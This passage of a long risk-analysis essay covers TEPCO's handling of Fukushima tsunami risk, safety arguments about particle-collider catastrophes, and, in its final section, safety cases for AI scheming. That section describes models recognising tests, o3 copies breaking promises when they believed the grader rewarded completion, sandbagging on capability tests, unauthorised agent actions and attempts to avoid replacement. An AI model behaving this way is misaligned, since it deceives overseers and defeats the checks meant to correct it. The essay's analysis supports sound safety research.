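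Some caution about the 15.7-metre figure was reasonable. It came from a hypothetical earthquake with no historical precedent off Fukushima, and the IAEA reports that Japanese scientists had not considered a magnitude 9 earthquake there credible. But TEPCO did not have to leave the plant exposed while it waited for a better estimate. In 2009, the civil engineers proposed a joint team to work on countermeasures. The water level was still undetermined because Muto had sent it for review, and another manager objected that TEPCO could not ask busy manufacturers to solve the problem without it.

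A seawall needs a design height, but a spare generator on a hill or a watertight door helps against a wide range of waves. The Japan Atomic Power Company waterproofed buildings at its Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima, between December 2008 and September 2009. Okuyama found that this cost 33 million yen, or roughly $350,000 at the time.

In 2012 an investigative commission of Japan's parliament described a "distortion of risk management" at TEPCO. TEPCO still maintains that its precautions were appropriate given what scientists knew.

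### What a return period means

In summer 2008 TEPCO's own estimate was that a tsunami would exceed the design height about once in 1,000 years. This is a *return period*, the average time between such events, and it is easy to mistake for a promise that the next one is centuries away. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 every year, the chance of at least one such tsunami during 40 years of operation is

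*1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^40 ≈ 3.9%*

For ten such sites, the chance that at least one floods within 40 years would be about 33% if the floods were independent. In practice, one earthquake can threaten several neighbouring plants, and the 2011 earthquake and tsunami affected five. This makes at least one flood less likely than if the floods were independent, but makes floods at several plants more likely.

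A wave above 10 metres, which would reach the main buildings, was rarer. In 2004 TEPCO put the chance at slightly under 1 in 100,000 per year. By the end of 2010, TEPCO's engineers may have known of an estimate slightly under 1 in 10,000 per year, according to a court judgment that Okuyama cites. TEPCO derived such figures partly from a weighted survey of specialists' opinions, much as the NRC did for pipe breaks, so a tenfold increase in six years is not surprising.

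By the industry's usual standards, even the lower estimate was too high to ignore. Designers commonly disregarded events rarer than once in a million years. Japan's 2006 guidelines also required them to consider geological faults that might have moved in about the past 126,000 years. In July 2008, Takao told other power companies that TEPCO's engineers wanted to consider a tsunami of similar rarity too.

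TEPCO had published a very different number in its probabilistic risk assessments, which it used to estimate that each of Units 1 to 4 had a 1 to 1.5 in 100 million chance of containment failure per year. The assessments covered only faults that began inside the plant, and left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

The plant also had what nuclear engineers call a cliff edge, a point beyond which a slightly worse event has a far worse outcome. Some of TEPCO's engineers took it for granted that water a metre above the ground around the buildings would cut off all power. After that, damage to the reactor core was nearly certain:

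*1/10,000 per year × 1 = 1 in 10,000 per year*

Okuyama argues that watertight doors, higher air intakes, portable power supplies and training could have cut the second factor to 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 at modest cost. At 1 in 100, the risk would have been 1 in a million per year, even with the same estimate of the tsunami's likelihood. The 1 in 100 figure is uncertain, because a wave full of debris might have broken some of the doors. But even at 1 in 10, these measures would have removed 90% of the risk.

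### One flood, many failures

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. Units 1 to 3 were running and shut down automatically, while Units 4 to 6 were out of service for maintenance. The shaking cut off all outside power, so the emergency diesel generators started. The IAEA found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety equipment, and up to this point the plant had responded as designed.

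The first wave arrived about 40 minutes later. It was 4 to 5 metres high, and the seawalls stopped it. About ten minutes after that, a second wave of 14 to 15 metres went over them.

The plant had 13 emergency generators, at least two for each reactor, and batteries that could run essential controls for about eight hours, but the flood reached nearly all of this equipment.

| Safeguard | What the flood did |
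|---|---|
| Seawater pumps | Swamped them on the shore, where they had no shelter. The ten water-cooled generators depended on them. |
| Water-cooled generators | Flooded many of them directly, since several stood in basements. |
| Air-cooled generators | Spared all three, but flooded the basement switchgear that connected two of them to Units 2 and 4. Only the one at Unit 6 still supplied power. |
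| Batteries and their panels | Disabled them at Units 1, 2 and 4 within about 15 minutes. They survived at Units 3, 5 and 6. |

The air-cooled generators added some variety to the plant's backup power because they did not need the seawater pumps. But the flood cut off their power too, because the equipment that carried it was in a basement.

Invented numbers show why counting generators was misleading. Suppose that outside power fails once in 10 years, and that each of a reactor's two generators then fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses AC power with a probability of

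*1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 per year*

A flood that disables both generators has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year and adds ten times as much risk. A third generator in the same basement would nearly eliminate the smaller risk but leave the flood risk unchanged.

The three reactors that had been running lost their cooling at different times. Operators at Unit 1 had just paused a cooling system, as their procedures required, to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. When the power failed, they could not see whether the system's valves were open, and they never got it working again. At Unit 2, a pump that ran on the reactor's own steam kept working for nearly three days. At Unit 3, the surviving batteries helped operators keep the core cool for about 35 hours. They then turned off an emergency pump that they feared would break, and could not lower the reactor's pressure enough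 for the replacement pump to inject water.

Each failure also made the others harder to control. By 3:30 p.m. on 12 March, workers had connected a mobile power supply to Unit 1 and prepared hoses to inject seawater. Six minutes later, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded in the reactor building and wrecked the power supply and the hoses. On 14 March an explosion at Unit 3 destroyed its hoses and disabled a vent that workers had prepared for Unit 2. The safeguards for one reactor depended on what happened at the neighboring reactor. The plant had no spare batteries for the controls, so staff took some from their own cars and bought others at hardware shops.

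The damaged reactors released large amounts of radioactive material, and the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. Units 5 and 6 survived because of the one working generator. Workers connected it to Unit 5 about 16 hours after the blackout began, using a link that TEPCO had added nearly a decade earlier. The links joined the reactors only in pairs, so the generator could not supply Units 1 to 4.

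### Why Onagawa survived

The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres to the north, was closer to the earthquake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) puts the tsunami there at 14.3 metres, compared with 13.1 metres at Fukushima Daiichi (published heights vary with the place and method of measurement). Onagawa shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it 14.7 metres above the sea, although early studies showed that past tsunamis in the region averaged about 3 metres.

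NucNet's *Safety Culture Protected Japan's Onagawa Nuclear Station, Researchers Say* reports that TEPCO, by contrast, lowered the Fukushima site from 35 metres above the sea to 10 to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater. NucNet also credits Yanosuke Hirai, a vice-president of Tohoku Electric until 1975, who was strict about safety.

Hirai's company deserves credit for building in a large margin, but by the Bulletin's figures the tsunami left only 40 centimetres of it. Water still got into one of Onagawa's auxiliary buildings. Higher ground makes a flood less likely, but does not by itself help a plant that floods anyway. A slightly higher wave would have tested whether Onagawa could cool its reactors after losing its main supplies.

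### Preparing for any loss of power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded to Fukushima with a requirement that does not depend on predicting the cause of an accident. The earlier blackout rule required plants to withstand a loss of AC power for what NRC guidance calls a "specified duration". After Fukushima, the NRC also ordered them to prepare for a loss of AC power with no fixed end, combined with the loss of normal access to cooling water. It made this requirement permanent in 2019 as rule 10 CFR 50.155. The industry calls its approach to meeting the requirement FLEX.

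A plant first relies on installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. Within hours, staff connect portable pumps and generators kept on site. For longer emergencies, the industry has run two national depots since 2014, one in the east and one in the west. Okuyama reports that each holds five sets of pumps, generators, water purifiers and other equipment, and can deliver to any US plant within 24 hours. Power and hose connections are standardized, so the same machines work at every plant.

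Events at Fukushima support the idea. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, TEPCO installed a connection at Unit 1 so that fire engines could pump in water to fight fires. In 2011 workers used it to cool the reactor, a use nobody had intended.

FLEX still relies on assumptions about the threat. The industry's standard planning scenario assumes that batteries and the equipment they supply survive, yet the flood disabled the batteries at three of Fukushima's reactors within minutes. The US rule requires plants to protect the portable equipment against natural hazards as severe as those the plant was originally designed to withstand, so a much larger flood might destroy it too. Staff must also be able to reach the connection points despite rubble and radiation. Equipment from a depot would have come too late for Unit 1, which lost its cooling at once, and a regional disaster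 could block delivery.

The equipment also needs people and money for as long as the plant runs, because staff have to maintain it and practise using it. Buying more of it is not always the best use of that money. TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant has 42 fire engines, a number that one of the company's executives called "extremely irrational". Okuyama found them parked together in two places, which leaves them open to another common-cause failure.

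### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Japanese courts have spent years deciding whether TEPCO's executives should have acted on the government's 2002 assessment. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, about $92 billion, in a shareholder suit. The court found the assessment "scientifically credible" and held that this obliged the executives to take precautions, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The shareholders had argued that measures such as an emergency power source on higher ground could have prevented the disaster, according to AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025). The executives replied that the risk was unpredictable.

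Two rulings in 2025 favored the executives. In March the Supreme Court finalized the acquittals of Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of negligence over the deaths of dozens of elderly people during the evacuation. Newsday reports that the court considered a tsunami of that size unforeseeable. In June the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13.3 trillion yen award. According to Nuclear Engineering International, presiding judge Toshikazu Kino said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not a sufficient basis for rushing into construction work. The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

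The amount of evidence needed to require a precaution should depend partly on its cost. The court that first acquitted the executives, in 2019, asked whether the warnings were strong enough to require them to stop the reactors. A shutdown would have been very expensive, and a disputed forecast might not justify it, but it takes much less evidence to justify spending 33 million yen on waterproofing.

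In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to victims of the accident. The majority reasoned that the government would probably have required a seawall designed for the calculated wave, but that the real tsunami was larger and came from more directions, so it would have flooded the plant anyway. One judge dissented, partly because watertight buildings could have protected the power supply even if water got past the wall.

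The tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu say in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that planners had "grossly underestimated" the earthquake that might strike the region. The courts may be right that the executives could not have been expected to make a better forecast. But the effect of a flood on the plant was much easier to predict than the flood itself. In 2012 TEPCO's spokesman Junichi Matsumoto told reporters it was "just common sense" that water covering the site would get into the buildings and disable the power supply.

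## Particle colliders, where no safeguard could help if the threat were real

Some people feared that particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, might make something that would consume the Earth. Waterproofing could have protected Fukushima's power supply from a wave that nobody could stop, but there is no similar precaution against a collider disaster, because nobody would know how to contain what the collision had made. Physicists could only leave the machine off or argue that the disaster would never begin.

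Physicists at Los Alamos had faced a similar question in the 1940s, when they asked whether an atomic bomb could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect one, but wanted more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental basis. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not find such a figure in the analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large.

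### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. When people worried that it might create black holes, the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote to *Scientific American* that this was not credible. He added that it might produce strangelets, though he thought a disaster implausible. The press took up the strangelet idea, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study. Wilczek then helped write the *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), a safety review that covered three dangers.

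Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks, and some theorists have speculated that such matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nearby nuclei, absorb them and grow. It might eventually turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius, as Dar, De Rújula and Heinz described in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). A positively charged one would repel nuclei and be harmless. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that a disaster required four things, all of which they considered unlikely: strange matter had to be stable in bulk, small lumps had to last long enough, their stable form had to be negatively charged, and the collider had to be able to make one.

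Vacuum decay would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If so, a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of lower-energy space that expanded at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached.

As for black holes, Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most about 10^−22 times as strong as the nuclear force. But advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions about why colliders could not make black holes, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be far stronger at tiny distances, and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but nobody has directly observed this.

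### The cosmic-ray argument

The main evidence against all three disasters is that similar collisions have already happened in nature without causing them. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth and other bodies. CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), compares these collisions with the collider's as follows.

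1. A cosmic ray with at least 10^17 electronvolts of energy that hits a stationary proton produces a collision at least as energetic as one at the LHC.
2. About 5 × 10^−14 such rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10^18 square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10^22 have hit it.
3. CERN expected about 10^17 collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors. Nature has therefore carried out the equivalent of roughly 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.
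4. The Sun's surface is 10,000 times larger, which gives a billion programmes there. All the stars in the visible universe together give about 10^31.
5. The Earth, the Sun and the other stars are still here, so these collisions do not destroy them.

The count is most persuasive for vacuum decay, because a bubble that formed anywhere close enough for its light to have reached us would have reached us too. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^47 comparable collisions in that region, against 2 × 10^11 planned for RHIC. If nature's 10^47 collisions have produced no bubble, the chance that RHIC's would produce one is at most about

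*(2 × 10^11) / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36*

The comparison with cosmic rays is incomplete for strangelets and black holes. A collider's beams meet head-on, so whatever they produce may be almost at rest. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon throws its products forward at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break apart before it could absorb anything.

Dar and colleagues therefore looked for head-on collisions in nature, and found them where cosmic rays hit each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift until they became part of a new star, which they would then destroy in something like a supernova. Dar and colleagues used the number of supernovae that astronomers see to calculate that the chance of RHIC making a dangerous strangelet was below 2 in a billion per year.

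### Why the argument needed dead stars

A fast black hole would stay intact but might pass straight through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculated that electrical drag would stop the lighter charged ones in the Earth and the heavier charged ones in the Sun. Most would start with a charge because the quarks that form them are charged. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity, and neither body could stop it. The survival of the Earth and the Sun therefore isn't evidence that stable, neutral black holes would be harmless.

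White dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, could stop these black holes. A black hole crossing the middle of a heavy white dwarf would meet roughly five million times as much matter as one crossing the Earth. Cosmic rays would have been making black holes on these stars for billions of years, and the trapped ones would have consumed the stars from inside. But astronomers see many white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

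How quickly a black hole grows depends on how far its extra-dimensional gravity reaches. Giddings and Mangano found that if the reach is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the planet. If the reach is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs before they reached the ages we observe. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. The table gives their results for the simplest theories, in which the number of dimensions determines the reach.

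| Dimensions, including time | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Effect on dense stars |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarfs would last only a few thousand years |
| 7 | 6–80 billion years | Heavy white dwarfs would last at most a few hundred million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | Neutron stars would last about 10 million years |

To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. For short reaches, they showed that even if the LHC made a stable black hole and the Earth trapped it, the harm would come too late to matter. Nobody engineered this protection, and it does not cover black holes that grow quickly, which they could only argue do not exist.

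### Kent's objections to the early bounds

The physicist Adrian Kent did not think RHIC was likely to destroy the Earth. He objected to what its defenders had concluded from their numbers. Over ten years of operation, Dar and colleagues' limit of 2 in a billion per year becomes 2 in 100 million. With 6 billion people alive at the time, that allows

*2 × 10^−8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120 expected deaths*

Kent doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious limit on the risk of catastrophe that Jaffe and colleagues drew from the Moon's survival was 1 in 100,000, which allows 60,000 expected deaths. British rules on nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk of accidents that might kill about five people below 1 in a million per year. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone would require a risk below about 10^−15 per year, before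 counting future generations.

Dar and colleagues had also written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But at their limit of 2 in a billion per year, the expected number of disasters over that time is one, so the limit was compatible with RHIC probably destroying the Earth.

The first version of Jaffe and colleagues' review described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how this had happened. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e^(−10,000), or practically zero. The fact that it has survived therefore seems extremely reassuring. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays should have made about one on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e^(−1),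 or 37%. The Moon's survival is thus very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, although it is strong evidence against near-certain disaster.

Kent (2000) had already played devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examining the assumptions behind the limits. Kent noted that the Moon's surface contains plenty of iron but very little gold, so it provides no useful limit if only nuclei as heavy as gold can make strangelets. The supernova argument fails if strangelets last for, say, a minute, which might be long enough to start a disaster on Earth but not to reach a star. Any limit depends on assuming that the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones, as well as on data. With the whole Earth at stake, Kent considered even a 1 in a million chance of a mistake in those assumptions alarmingly high.

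In reply, Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the limit by the world's population was "absurd". Jaffe and colleagues instead removed the reassuring descriptions, said they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable, and rested their case on theory. They argued that no limit holds if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics, and that finding a hole in the cosmic-ray evidence does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

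The second reply is a good one. The limits give the largest risk the evidence allows, not an estimate of the actual risk, and Kent agreed that the true risk might be zero. But the safety case then depends on how much anyone should trust the theory. Kent accepted that such a case might be defensible, but Brookhaven had presented a different one to the public.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

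Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this concern into a formula. A safety report can only give the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. The overall probability also has to include the possibility that the argument is flawed:

*P(disaster) = P(disaster, if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if flawed) × P(flawed)*

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so the chance that it is flawed is only 1 in 1,000, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is still only 1 in 1,000.

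*(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in a million*

The result is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the first term smaller would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Even with a first term that small, the result would still be 1 in a million if the chances of a flaw and of disaster given a flaw stayed the same.

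To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at mistakes in calculations, models and theories. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. One estimate from a statistical model is that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

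The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a failed model. It released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin relied on a failed theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats its interior.

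Dar and colleagues' strangelet argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the yearly risk they calculated.

These figures show that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not excessive, but they don't show how often a flaw matters. Unlike a wrong drug dose, which can hurt a patient directly, a slip in a safety argument usually leaves its conclusion true. The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what that chance is. For the LHC, they supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15%, which they thought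 too bold to assume without further argument.

Such an argument might start from Jaffe and colleagues' list of four conditions. Suppose the safety case for strangelets were worthless, and each condition then had a 1 in 10 chance of being true. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all four being true would be 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. But a single misunderstanding about quarks could make several of them true together, so the real chance could be higher.

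Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% raises a reported risk of 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million. Collider physicists could use cosmic rays as evidence, but when a risk is hard to analyse, bgarfinkel writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, people tend to stay worried because it is hard to become confident that the risk is small.

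Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) pointed out a flaw in RHIC's safety case after the collider had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so even if most planets were destroyed, the survivors' inhabitants would look back on a long, safe history. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this bias by using the Earth's date of formation. If disasters were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. This gave a limit of 10^−12 per year for the risk from colliders.

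*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes this repair and identifies "a fundamental error": the reasoning works only if a disaster is as good at preventing a planet from forming as at destroying it afterwards, which is not true of most of the disasters Tegmark and Bostrom considered. The white-dwarf evidence does not have the original problem. People could have lived on Earth and found no old white dwarfs in the sky, so seeing many is real evidence.

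### Whether several arguments solve the problem

Ord and colleagues thought the safety case for the LHC was stronger than the one for RHIC because Giddings and Mangano had three arguments against a black-hole disaster. First, black holes should evaporate. Second, if they don't, they should keep their electric charge, so any made by cosmic rays would have stopped in the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. Third, if black holes are both stable and neutral, either they grow too slowly to matter or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist.

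Suppose that any one of these arguments would rule out disaster if it were sound, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, all three arguments fail 1 time in a billion. If the chance of disaster when they all fail is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is 1 in a trillion. But if there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance of a single mistake that defeats all three, the risk is about 1 in 100 million, or 10,000 times higher. A fourth argument that contained the same mistake would not help. The protection from having several arguments therefore depends on how much they share, as it does with two encryption schemes that the same discovery would break.

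Two of the arguments were linked on purpose. A black hole loses its charge through a process that relies on much the same quantum principles as evaporation. If physicists are wrong about those principles, both probably fail, and the black hole stays charged and easy to stop. Here the dependence makes the case safer. The third argument relies mainly on ordinary gravity and the observed ages of stars, so a mistake about evaporation would not undermine it.

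But astronomical evidence always depends partly on theory. Kent warned that if the theory of strangelets is wrong, the limits drawn from nature may be wrong too, because physicists used theory to derive them. The white-dwarf argument likewise depends on assumptions about how cosmic rays make black holes and how those black holes grow. The checks also tend to involve the same people. Mangano, for example, co-wrote both the black-hole study and the CERN safety report that relies on it.

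Outside critics can reduce that problem, though they also make mistakes. Plaga's *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008) described a black hole that would grow at first and then give off dangerous amounts of radiation, without leaving traces in the stars. It also proposed ways of operating colliders that would reduce any remaining risk. Giddings and Mangano's reply, *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), showed that Plaga had used a formula for ordinary gravity where it did not apply. His black hole would emit about a tenth of a microwatt, not 10^16 watts, so his figure was too high by a factor of 10^23. Ord and colleagues recommend making such exchanges part of the assessment. One team would try to assess the risk objectively, another would play devil's advocate and try to demonstrate a risk, and the two would repeatedly criticise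 each other's work.

The LHC has run for years, and searches there have found no microscopic black holes, according to *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024). This is better evidence than the Earth's survival, because people would still be alive to see an ordinary black hole evaporate in a detector. But physicists are planning a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. The old argument does not carry over directly, because cosmic rays energetic enough to match the new collider are rarer and the black holes could be heavier. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the analysis for this machine in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*. In their summary, they claim to rule out only charged stable black holes.

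## AI safeguards that assume the model may be working against its developer

Physicists could not add a safeguard against a collider disaster. AI developers can limit what a model is able to do and check its work, but the model might try to defeat those safeguards.

*Scheming* means that a model covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing cooperative. The threat hypothesis is that a particular model is doing this. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a model, inside the company that built it, might falsify safety research, hide its abilities from testers, or tamper with its successor's training data.

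### Why passing a test proves little

An aligned model behaves well in a test because it has no reason not to. A scheming model that recognises the test also behaves well, because its developer might otherwise retrain it or shut it down.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and that an aligned model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. A schemer that doesn't realise it is in a test passes 5% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is scheming falls to

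*(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.6%*

But if a schemer usually recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, the chance hardly changes:

*(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%*

A failure would still raise the chance in this second case to about 36%. Further passes would add little evidence, because a model that recognises one test can probably recognise similar ones.

Some models recognise tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives an example from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Apollo found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

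### How likely scheming is

Some of the best recent evidence concerns a related trait called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, this model behaves exactly like an aligned one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished reward-seeking from alignment by changing what models believed about the grader.

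1. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run, without safety training.
2. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
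3. They gave each copy a coding task that required it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The copy could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so by late in training the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty. A tester who saw only the last figure, 9%, might think the model fairly trustworthy. The documents were needed because some models suspected a trap when a prompt simply told them what the grader wanted, and they chose the answer that would look good.

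The study shows that training can make good behaviour depend on oversight, but it covers one training run and mostly short tasks, and safety training might have changed the result. The increase was also smaller or uncertain on some of the other coding tests. The method cannot distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that is scheming, meaning that it seeks reward to protect a hidden goal.

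In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) are sceptical of research on scheming. They compare it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals and relied too much on anecdotes. This is a fair warning against relying on striking transcripts, but it applies less to Højmark and colleagues, who compared rates over about 300 trials in each condition.

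Models have also misbehaved outside experiments on scheming. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents in a British safety evaluation took unauthorised actions online. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that models have tried to undermine human control in some experiments, for example to avoid being replaced, but says current models are too limited for people to lose control of them.

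None of this gives a probability of scheming, and results for one model may not apply to the next. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks tests for scheming as the organisation's second priority because "They cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." Its first priority is now to study how scheming might arise as training changes. A low estimate of the probability therefore rests mostly on judgement. The estimates for pipe breaks did too, but they could draw on decades of experience of how the material fails.

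### The arguments a safety case can use

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues, who came from Apollo, the UK's AI Safety Institute and several other organisations, set out how a developer might make one about scheming. They split the risk into three factors:

*P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it does)*

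They proposed three main arguments and two supporting ones, each meant to show that one of these factors is small.

| Argument | Type | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot scheme | Improbability | The model fails tests of the reasoning that scheming requires |
| It could not do serious harm if it schemed | Conditional | It fails tests of dangerous abilities, such as sabotage and hacking |
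| Safeguards would stop the harm | Conditional | The safeguards work even when a skilled team tries to defeat them |
| Tests would reveal scheming before release | Improbability | The model behaves well in many tempting situations, and testers can show that it is not faking |
| Training is unlikely to produce a schemer | Improbability | The training has none of the features that produced signs of scheming before |

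Balesni and his co-authors used the last two only as supporting arguments because they thought the science of alignment was too immature for a safety case to rest on it.

The second argument is that the threat, even if real, is too weak to matter. This argument is conditional even though it involves no safeguards. It resembles the calculation that some black holes would grow too slowly to harm the Earth.

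Progress in AI has since weakened the first two arguments. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation showed in 2024 that leading models could scheme in controlled settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that some developers' tests no longer rule out a "high" level of risk from their models' hacking abilities. Developers of the most capable models therefore have to rely more on the argument that safeguards would stop the harm.

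All three main arguments share a weakness because each depends on knowing what the model can do. A scheming model has a reason to deliberately underperform on capability tests, which is called *sandbagging*. If it succeeds, the developer may conclude that it cannot scheme, that it cannot do harm, and that a team of testers can stand in for it when trying to defeat the safeguards. One deception would then undermine all three arguments, which is a common-cause failure.

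Balesni and colleagues suggest three responses to sandbagging. A developer could show that the model is unable to sandbag, watch for signs that it intends to, or train it on examples of excellent work so that its abilities are hard to hide. The last response assumes that the model cannot resist the training and that the examples come from someone at least as capable as the model. The second condition becomes harder to meet as models improve.

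Greater ability can also increase several factors at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 10 chance of being able to scheme, a 1 in 10 chance of scheming if it can, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster if it does. Its successor is certainly able to scheme, has the same 1 in 10 chance of doing so, and would get past the safeguards 1 time in 10.

*first model: 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000*

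*successor: 1 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 100*

The risk is a thousand times higher, although the successor is no more inclined to scheme.

### Control, and why the argument expires

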